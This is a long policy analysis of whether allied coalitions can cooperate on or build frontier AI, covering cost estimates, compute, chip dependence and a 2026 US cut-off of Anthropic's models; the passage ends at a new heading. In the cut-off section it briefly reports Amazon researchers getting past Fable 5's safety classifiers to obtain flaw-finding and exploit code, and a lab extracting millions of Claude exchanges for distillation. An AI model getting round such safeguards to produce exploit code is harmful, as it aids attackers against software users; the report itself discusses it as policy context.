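The US–China science and technology agreement shows that rivals can cooperate for decades. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. It gave their government agencies a framework for joint research on subjects such as health, farming, energy and the weather. In one project, American and Chinese health officials followed about 250,000 women in China and showed that folic acid pills could prevent serious birth defects. American researchers couldn't easily have run a study that large at home, and both countries could use the result.

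The agreement became harder to defend as China's technology improved. American critics argued that it helped a competitor, while supporters warned that American scientists would lose data and contacts if it ended. The two governments extended it for six months in 2023 and again in 2024, then let it lapse in August 2024. In December they renewed it for five years, backdated to August.

The new version covers only basic research between government agencies. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, and adds protections for researchers and rules on sharing data. Cooperation survived because the two sides removed the subjects in which they compete most. The agreement is therefore a poor precedent for a joint AI laboratory that includes China, but a better one for research on subjects such as weather or disease.

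How easily countries can cooperate on AI safety may depend on the safety measure. In a study that Hatz reviews, Ding compared how the United States worked with Russia and with China on nuclear safety. Simple safety measures were easier to share, but complex ones required closer technical work and more trust, because each side risked revealing secrets about its weapons. By the same logic, Washington and Beijing could warn each other about an AI accident without revealing much, but testing each other's models would be far harder.

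### A European centre for military AI

The newest small group is European. On 19 and 20 November 2026, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden declared that they intended to join France in setting up the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID). The center will be in Rennes, in western France, and is meant to speed up the use of AI in military operations. Other like-minded states can join, according to onvista's *Fünf EU-Länder planen Zentrum für KI in der Verteidigung* (2026).

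France first planned the centre within NATO's network of specialist centres. In October La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026) reported that Britain, Germany and Italy supported it despite early American resistance. But NATO had paused the creation of new centres while it reviewed its policy. France decided to go ahead outside that framework, according to EconoTimes' *France Seeks NATO Recognition for Planned Rennes Defense AI Center* (2026). It still hopes for NATO's recognition, according to Euronews' *France to spearhead new AI defence resilience centre with partners* (2026). Britain was not among the countries that declared in November that they intended to join.

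The partners want to compare methods, follow new technology and learn from troops who have used AI. The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France* (2026) reports that they have yet to write the centre's founding texts but hope to have it fully operating in 2027. The funding was also unsettled in mid-November. A small centre can start this quickly because it doesn't have to build much, but that also means it won't replace the American companies, such as Palantir, that supply much of Europe's military AI software.

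ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) sets a much more demanding goal. The Estonian think tank wants European allies to be able to use AI in defence without the United States, including advanced models that coordinate operations on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere. ICAID could help armies agree on what they need and buy compatible systems, but the armies would still need someone to supply the models and the chips to run them.

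### Who could end each arrangement

The cases differ in how easily one side could stop cooperating and in what leverage the weaker side had. "Weaker" is a rough description in the fighter programmes, because which partner is stronger depends on the part of the aircraft.

| Arrangement | Who could end it | How fast | What the weaker side held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime nuclear sharing | The US Congress, by passing a law | As soon as the law took effect | Scientists and access to uranium |
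| Mutual Defence Agreement, 1958 text | Either side for the exchange of information; otherwise both together | After the first ten years, one to six years' notice | Its own weapons, and bases |
| AUKUS technology sharing | Any partner; Washington controls the export exemption | A rule change can restrict a technology quickly | Bases, money for American shipyards, specialist skills |
| GCAP | Any partner, at a heavy cost to the others | Depends on the exit terms and on contracts | Money and a share of the design |
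| FCAS | France or Germany, in practice | At the next funding decision | Money, and orders for aircraft |
| Trade and Technology Council | Either side | By not holding another meeting | Access to a large market |
| US–China science agreement | Either side, by refusing to renew it | At the end of each five-year term | Data, patients and places to do research |

The Mutual Defence Agreement had the longest notice period because each five-year term ended on a fixed date. A government that missed the deadline for one term had to wait until the end of the next, which could be almost six years away. This gave Britain time to prepare for the agreement's end, and a hostile US president could not stop the exchange overnight by cancelling the agreement.

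But the treaty also let each country decide whether a particular transfer would be an "unreasonable risk" to its security, so the United States could withhold a secret at any time without ending the treaty. The treaty also did not cover everything that Britain's deterrent needed. Britain gave up its own long-range missile in 1960 and planned to buy an American one, Skybolt, which the United States cancelled two years later. Britain then had to negotiate for a replacement, the submarine-launched Polaris, while its own bombers were ageing.

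A country that wanted an equally durable AI agreement would need a long notice period for ending the agreement and for withdrawing each service it relied on, including updates and computing. It would also need to limit the supplier's right to withhold those services on security grounds. Washington has never fully given up that right, even for Britain, so the country would still need something Washington didn't want to lose. American bases in Britain served that purpose in the 1950s, and Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory chips might now.

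## Whether a coalition could afford to reach the frontier

Britain had to build its own bomb before it got the fullest American cooperation. A coalition that wanted its own frontier model, to use or to bargain with, would first need the money, and estimates of how much differ enormously. Abecassis and colleagues project that the world's most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and the most expensive computing cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht thinks a joint project would cost about $500 billion over four years.

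### One training run or a whole programme

Abecassis and colleagues projected the costs of two leading 2025 projects three years ahead, using past growth rates. Training xAI's Grok 4 cost $480 million, which grows to $6.6 billion if costs rise 2.4 times a year ($0.48 billion × 2.4³). The hardware in the cluster behind Grok 3 cost $3 billion, which grows to $20.6 billion at 1.9 times a year ($3 billion × 1.9³).

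| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.48 billion | $1.15 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The results depend heavily on the growth rate. If training costs tripled every year, the 2028 run would cost $13 billion. Even if they grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, a run would cost $38 billion by 2030. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the underlying data have serious limitations, and they cite Dario Amodei's much higher forecast of $5–10 billion for a run in 2026.

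Neither figure is an annual budget. The training figure covers electricity and hardware use during the run, but not staff, and a leading developer may do several runs a year. Leicht instead estimates the cost of everything a new developer would need.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other help for voters | $80 billion |
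| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented computers and existing public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Power stations and grid improvements | $10 billion |
| Electricity | $3 billion |
| Foreign coding agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht presents these as informed guesses and admits that the chip figures could be far off. Some smaller items also look wrong. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the $5–8 million a year each that he mentions, they would cost less than $5 billion. His electricity budget would cover less than a year of power for 5.5 gigawatts of data centres at $80 per megawatt-hour. Neither problem changes the total much, because chips and data centres make up more than half of it.

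The two estimates are closer than they look, because a final training run accounts for only part of a developer's spending on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. If a single $6.6 billion run made up a similar share in 2028, the developer's research computing would cost between $29 billion and $69 billion that year. Leicht's budget for computing, including rentals, averages $75–81 billion a year, and most of that buys equipment that lasts for several years.

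American developers' spending plans suggest that Leicht's total is more likely too low than too high. OpenAI projects a compute bill of $856 billion through 2030 (Shilov 2026, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*). Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). An earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus listed $518 billion in commitments, most of which it could not cancel (Dina 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). These sums include the cost of serving customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. But half of OpenAI's projected bill would still be about a third more than Leicht's whole computing budget.

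Leicht's project would use about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. New York City uses 5.7 gigawatts on average (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*). A Blackwell chip does a little over twice the work of an H100, so the project would have slightly more compute than the five leading developers together used at the end of 2025.

That may not be enough, because those developers are growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The coalition could take up to four years to reach that size. It could use a larger share of its compute for research because it would have few customers at first, but OpenAI expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027.

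A late starter would have a better chance if the leaders slowed down, and they may have to. The AI industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute can keep growing faster than the industry's only until they use most of the supply. After that, quadrupling it every year would require the industry's spending to more than double annually.

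### What taxpayers would pay

Leicht's total is $125 billion a year. The EU, Canada and Australia, which he thinks are the most likely members, together produce roughly $25 trillion a year, so the project would cost 0.5% of their output. If Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, combined output would be about $35 trillion and the share would fall to 0.35%. The table divides the cost in proportion to the size of each economy.

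| Member | Approximate yearly output | Yearly payment, three members | Yearly payment, six members |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $21 trillion | $105 billion | $74 billion |
| Japan | $4.3 trillion | – | $15 billion |
| Britain | $4 trillion | – | $14 billion |
| Canada | $2.3 trillion | $11 billion | $8 billion |
| South Korea | $1.9 trillion | – | $7 billion |
| Australia | $1.8 trillion | $9 billion | $6 billion |

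Rich countries have paid for projects of this size before. Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year, and the Apollo programme at 0.8%. But a single government funded each of them. The EU's payment in the smaller coalition would equal nearly half of the EU's 2026 budget, so most of the money would have to come from national treasuries. Leicht compares the sum to Germany's special debt packages. Germany approved a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025, but it plans to spend it over twelve years, on roads, railways and other things that voters already use.

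American companies spend far more. Brookings expected five of them to invest over $700 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that four of them (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) now plan to spend $720–740 billion, not counting Oracle. The coalition's $125 billion a year would be about 17% of that, and its four-year budget would cover about eight months of the four companies' spending.

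This comparison makes the coalition look weaker than it would be, because much of the American spending pays for cloud services, advertising systems and products with billions of users. A more important difference is that OpenAI expects customers to cover most of its costs, while the coalition would have almost no sales for its first two years or so. OpenAI therefore expects to burn through only $278 billion of cash by 2030, despite its $856 billion compute bill. The coalition's governments would have to put in more money than OpenAI needs from investors and lenders, though they would own a valuable company if the project succeeded.

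### What the coalition already has

Existing public computers would cover only a small part of the need. Abecassis and colleagues cite an October 2025 count of known clusters, in which the United States had the equivalent of 1.08 million H100s and the other G7 countries had 79,000. The count misses most of the world's chips, but the gap is still very large. The table shows the main public projects and one large South Korean purchase.

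| Place | Compute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Jupiter, a supercomputer with about 24,000 AI chips | Running |
| France | Alice Recoque, a supercomputer of similar rank | Planned for 2026 |
| EU | Up to seven AI Gigafactories, with at least 100,000 chips each in the original plan | Bidding opened in July 2026; first sites expected around mid-2028 |
| Japan | 27,500 Nvidia chips for the Noetra venture | Planned; first main model due around 2028 |
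| South Korea | Over 260,000 Nvidia chips, up to 50,000 of them for the government | Announced in October 2025 |
| Canada | C$2 billion for AI computing | Set aside in 2024 |

The EU also runs a network of AI Factories, which give researchers and small companies time on public supercomputers such as Jupiter. Leicht would take these machines away from their current users for the project.

The Gigafactories matter most, and they are behind schedule. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues expected five of them by 2027 and counted on more than €20 billion of EU commitments. Brookings points out that the public commitment has shrunk since the EU announced the programme. If the Commission attracts the private investment it hopes for, total funding will be about $35 billion. Leicht's figures imply a cost of about $95,000 per chip, including its share of a data centre, so this would buy roughly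 370,000 chips instead of 700,000.

Canada's money would buy about 15,000 chips at the same price. Adding Jupiter, Noetra and the South Korean government's share gives between 490,000 and 820,000 chips, about a sixth to a quarter of Leicht's 3 million. Japan and South Korea might not join, and all these countries bought or planned their computers for other purposes.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that building a new data centre in Germany or Britain would take up most of a four-year project. Leicht replies that governments can move much faster in an emergency, as Germany did in 2022 when it built terminals for imported gas within ten months. He would spread the data centres among places with spare power, such as Scandinavia, Spain, France and Australia.

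The project could rent computers in the meantime, but renting is getting more expensive. Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices had risen by about 30% in 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much compute. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year to use xAI's data centres. At that price, Leicht's $25 billion would rent a similar amount for twenty months.

### Following the frontier for less

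A coalition might not need any of this if it could follow the leaders cheaply. Z.ai spent about $216 million on research compute in the year to mid-2025, about 4% of what OpenAI had spent in 2024. That figure excludes hardware Z.ai owned, and its budget has probably grown since. Even so, by October 2026 Z.ai had the best open-weight model on an index of hacking and cyber-defence skills, only six or seven months behind the best closed models. A coalition could afford to fund a developer like Z.ai many times over.

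Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects most of the recent estimates of how far open models lag. The August figure in the table comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Published | Abilities tested | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
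| May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The general figures come from an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI compares the average gap in early 2026 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap can narrow suddenly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important tests. Ten weeks before the release, Amodei had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities.

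Public tests may overstate the ability of open models, because developers can tune a model for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. A government choosing a model for its tax office or cyber defences should give more weight to the private results, since its own work will not resemble a public test.

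So a coalition could afford to follow several months behind the frontier. Closing the remaining gap is much harder, and the low reported costs of Chinese models understate what it would take. DeepSeek, for example, put the cost of the final training of its V3 model at about $5.6 million. If final runs took the same share of its research computing as Denain and Wu found elsewhere, the full computing cost was $25–58 million, excluding staff.

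Figures from three companies give little reason to expect big savings on experiments for a follower, though three are too few to settle the question. A follower should be able to skip some experiments by copying what works, and final runs would then take a larger share of its spending than they do at OpenAI. MiniMax's share is 23%, which fits that expectation, but it drops to about 12% without the company's video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

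Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up. It could invent better methods, but the leaders can test more ideas and pay more for researchers. It could also copy the leaders' methods. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months, and several laboratories had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders move on while a follower trains a new model, and they can copy useful ideas from followers too.

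The most promising method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek used its R1 model to improve several smaller models this way. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test and 62% on a hard science test, compared with 97% and 72% for R1. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% and 34%, so a very small model performs much worse than R1. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

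Distillation also requires access to the stronger model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. A laboratory owned by allied governments could hardly do the same without causing a serious dispute, and it would have nothing to extract if American companies kept their best models private. This cheap method therefore works best while Washington allows open sales, which is also when a coalition least needs its own model.

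### American chips and coding agents

Even with $500 billion, the coalition would depend on American companies for its chips. Brookings suggests supporting chip production at Samsung and at Rapidus, a new Japanese manufacturer, but doesn't expect this to close the gap at the frontier.

The world makes enough chips for such a project. The industry added the equivalent of roughly 13 million H100s in 2025, and Leicht's 3 million Blackwells, equal to about 7 million H100s, would arrive over four years. Other buyers have ordered much of the supply in advance, so the coalition would have to pay well, but getting export approval would be harder. Leicht doubts that a government willing to block exports of a frontier model would freely allow exports of the chips to build another.

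Chips delivered before an export ban would become outdated quickly. Berg and Ho assume that the computing power a dollar buys rises by 30% a year, so after four years the same money buys almost three times as much. A project that lost its supply halfway through would have to compete against increasingly better hardware. Because chips age this quickly, the first ones would also need replacing at about the end of the four years, so spending would have to continue beyond the $500 billion.

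The coalition would also depend on coding agents, a newer kind of AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. Leicht expects them to outnumber human workers at leading laboratories in 2027. The best ones are American, and Anthropic has limited the use of its most advanced models for building rival frontier models. Without good agents, the coalition's 3,000 technical staff would work much more slowly than their competitors.

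Leicht's $3 billion would pay for foreign agents for the first 18 months, after which he hopes the project could use its own agents. He suggests that OpenAI might sell them if Anthropic refused, or that the coalition could offer to run the agents in its own data centres. If nobody would sell them, the coalition could use open-weight models instead. That would put its tools as well as its model some months behind, but it would not be a reason to stop work.

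This handicap will probably grow as AI contributes more to AI research. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that this contribution was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. A coalition that started in 2027 with second-best agents might lose some speed. If it waited until 2030, its competitors' agents could be improving their own successors faster than the coalition's researchers could follow.

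## Whether allies can count on American AI

Many governments that rely on American AI have worried that Washington could cut them off. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for every customer. The public version returned on 1 July.

### How the cut-off happened

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, let them repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the offer would be extended to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. ComplexDiscovery lists Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands among them. The offer went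 to organisations that met Anthropic's security requirements, not to their governments.

The same day, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government test powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Testing was voluntary, and the order ruled out mandatory licences.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon soon got past some of these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

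According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials, who reportedly also feared that people in China had gained access. An official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night but kept its older ones running. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow flaw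 did not justify recalling a product, and that the same standard would stop every frontier developer from releasing models.

### Why a nationality rule is hard to apply online

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending the models abroad or releasing them to foreigners inside the United States. A company can roughly apply the first rule by blocking foreign internet addresses. The second is much harder to apply, because neither an internet address nor a payment card reveals a person's citizenship.

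Suppose three engineers in a California office share a company account. One is American, one is a Canadian with permanent residence, and one is a Canadian on a temporary work visa. Only the third counts as a foreign national under American export rules, but Anthropic sees only the company's account. To comply with the order, it would have to check passports or immigration papers for everyone who used the account. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own products would have to check their customers too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to do this in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

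The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Albergotti (2026) points out in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that foreigners work on frontier models at all the major American laboratories. If the government applied the same rule to every laboratory, developing such models with their current staff might become illegal.

It is also unclear whether using an online model counts as an export. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if someone releases the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user receives answers but never sees the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

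The rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. This weakens the case the government could make for controlling access to a model because distillation lets users copy some of its abilities. Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, which is a strange basis for excluding Britons. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on some of these grounds, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

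### Who lost access, and how allies reacted

The order exempted no country. Britain, Japan and South Korea had signed both Technology Prosperity Deals and the Pax Silica declaration, and their citizens lost access on the same evening as everyone else. Neither arrangement had promised them a supply of models, so Washington broke no commitment.

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption but did not get one. A single anonymous source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of it, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

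The practical losses were probably smaller than the political shock. TNW describes British hospitals and financial firms losing tools they had built into their work, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and customers could return to an older Claude model. Cyber defenders lost more, because they lost Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding software flaws. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost an offer of access rather than a tool it was already using. Anthropic had made the offer to the EU in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

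Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Évian, France, a few days after the order. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that they discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Newsday (2026) reports that French president Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" and warned that American AI companies could lose value if access could disappear so suddenly. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis because so many systems could depend on a single provider.

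France responded with complaints and new contracts. Prime minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that civil servants would get a tool based on Mistral's AI, and that a French company would replace the American firm Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency. Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that Palantir said its contract there remained in force. Cohere's chief AI officer reported a "huge" amount of interest from new customers. But European governments kept working with Washington. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands signed the Pax Silica declaration around the end of the same month.

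### What ended the restriction

The Commerce Department eased its controls for American organizations first. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he cites "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic and the company's promise to work with the government on future releases. Four days later the department lifted the remaining controls.

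Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. Government researchers tested it and, according to Anthropic, found the safeguards extremely strong. But Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If so, the fix removed little danger and mainly gave the government a reason to change its mind, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in presenting the original problem as minor.

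The company also made concessions, promising to give the government earlier access to important new models, quickly report serious ways around its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to settle the dispute. Trump softened his position after meeting Anthropic's Dario Amodei at the G7, according to TNW's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

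The government may also have wanted time to strengthen its own defences. On 12 June an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the national security agencies had done so, perhaps within a few weeks. The controls ended roughly on that schedule.

Allied pressure is the least convincing explanation for why Washington lifted the controls. It lifted them for everyone, without first creating an exemption for trusted partners. Officials had indicated that any retreat would probably be global, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Allies' complaints may still have made the ban politically harder to maintain. So may a critical letter from more than 100 American and allied cyber experts, described in GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, and the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).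 But the published terms deal with Anthropic's safeguards and its cooperation with Washington.

Foreign security agencies had to wait longer than the public. The table shows when various users gained or regained access.

| User | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Listed American companies and agencies | Mythos 5 | Approved on 26 June, after two weeks |
| The public worldwide | Fable 5 | 1 July |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 | September, about three months after Anthropic's offer |
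| Britain's AI Security Institute | Mythos 5.1 | Reportedly none before its release on 1 September |

Washington caused only part of ENISA's delay. Anthropic and the EU had been negotiating since late May and argued for months about what kind of access the agency should have, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

### An accident or a pattern

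The cut-off may well have been a domestic accident. It came ten days after the White House had ruled out mandatory licences, and S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies did not review the order. The government was also feuding with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had declared the company a risk to military supply chains. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery".

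On this view, the shutdown was a mistake that ended because of commercial interests. It hurt American customers and a company that investors had just valued at $965 billion. Foreign customers benefited when it ended, although Washington had ignored their governments' requests.

The government's treatment of OpenAI makes it harder to blame everything on the feud. On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but, at the government's request, released them only to a small group of partners. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to approve these partners first. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, after more testing. In a second *Scoop* (2026), a White House official told Axios that companies don't need permission to release models. OpenAI also called the arrangement voluntary, but said it shouldn't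 become the long-term default.

The limits on GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks and affected Americans too, but they show that the government was willing to delay a leading model from a company with which it had no comparable dispute. In the letter that partly restored Mythos 5, Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence rules and remove organisations from the approved list. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that the June order may be an early step towards treating access to AI as a security matter.

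In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it. The *Financial Times* reported that comparable American organisations did get access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. But the release is weak evidence of American policy, because it was one company's decision, Anthropic has not explained it, and the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier.

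Commercial interest is most likely to protect access to ordinary models, because American companies would lose a lot of money if they couldn't sell them abroad. It offers less protection for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic sells to only a few organisations. An ally can reasonably expect to buy good American AI with occasional interruptions, but it can't count on getting the strongest cyber models, or on getting them as early as American agencies do.

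### What the Netherlands gained from ASML

An ally that wants firmer guarantees needs something to bargain with, so some writers want middle powers to pool their chokepoints. The Netherlands has long had one of the strongest, ASML's chipmaking machines.

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an extreme-ultraviolet machine to a Chinese chipmaker. American officials lobbied against the sale, and the following year the Dutch let the licence expire before ASML had shipped the machine.

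In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. These companies would lose business if Dutch and Japanese competitors kept selling there, so Washington pressed both governments to impose similar restrictions. The three countries reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, which use older technology than its most complex ones.

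In October 2023 Washington, acting without its allies, extended American export controls to some older ASML machines because they contain American parts. The Dutch took over the licensing of those machines in September 2024. That December the United States exempted the Netherlands and Japan from new rules on foreign-made equipment because both already had similar controls.

The Netherlands therefore mainly gained the right to keep licensing ASML's exports, as long as Dutch rules stayed close to American ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration also put the Netherlands and Japan on a list of 18 allies that could buy AI chips with few limits. The Trump administration scrapped that scheme in May, before companies had to comply. Neither country got a public guarantee of access to frontier models.

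Harder bargaining might still have worked. There is no public sign that the Dutch asked for access to AI in return for the controls. Their government shared some of Washington's concerns about Chinese weapons, and ChatGPT was only two months old when the three countries reached their understanding. The controls also hurt ASML less than they might have, because Chinese customers rushed to buy machines that were still allowed. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 26% in 2023 to 36% in 2024.

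China responded within days of the Dutch publishing their rules in 2023, announcing controls on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. One power can punish a small country for cooperating with the other, even if the small country gains little from cooperating.

### How Washington could answer a threat

The United States could press the Netherlands partly because ASML needs American suppliers. The light source in ASML's most advanced machines comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. If the Dutch withheld machines, Washington could withhold parts and engineers, and both countries' chip industries would suffer.

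The United States could also retaliate outside the chip industry. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, and the talks resumed. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, then resumed it when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. A government that depends on American markets or military protection would have to decide whether better access to AI was worth risking them.

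China's experience shows that a country controlling a chokepoint can still win concessions from Washington. In 2025 Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for cars, electronics and weapons. Shortages forced some carmakers to stop production. That autumn the United States agreed to lower some tariffs and suspend a new export rule for a year, and China postponed its widest restrictions. But China has a huge economy and doesn't depend on American troops for its defence, so it could withstand much more retaliation than the Netherlands or South Korea.

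Pooling would help most with trade. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, in a dispute over Greenland. EU governments discussed retaliating against €93 billion of American goods, and Trump withdrew the threat within days. Share prices had also fallen and NATO had begun talks on Arctic security, so the joint response may not have been decisive. Still, the EU could threaten far more American trade than the Netherlands could alone.

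A coalition would need to share the losses when Washington singled out one member. If South Korea stopped exporting memory chips and lost American orders, for example, the other members could buy some of the chips or compensate the manufacturers. But they could not easily replace the American troops who help defend South Korea. A coalition would therefore do better to make limited demands, such as advance notice before losing access to American AI and continued service for hospitals and cyber defenders. Washington could grant these more easily than equal access to its best models.

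The June cut-off did not test such a strategy. Public accounts of the G7 talks describe requests and warnings, but no threat to withhold machines, memory or energy.

### A warning without the model

Allies may sometimes get information from frontier AI even when they can't use the models. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

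The United States also briefed Britain. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency judged the discovery new and valid and said it affected algorithms now in use. Like the companies, the agency saw no immediate threat.

The briefing was useful to Britain. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect newer American encryption standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers, so British agencies can replace vulnerable systems without having the model that found the problem. But they can't use that model to check other systems, and they depend on Washington and two American companies to tell them what else it finds. Governments that Washington did not brief are worse off, because the public announcement doesn't identify which of their systems are at risk.

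## Whether coalitions have changed the rules for AI

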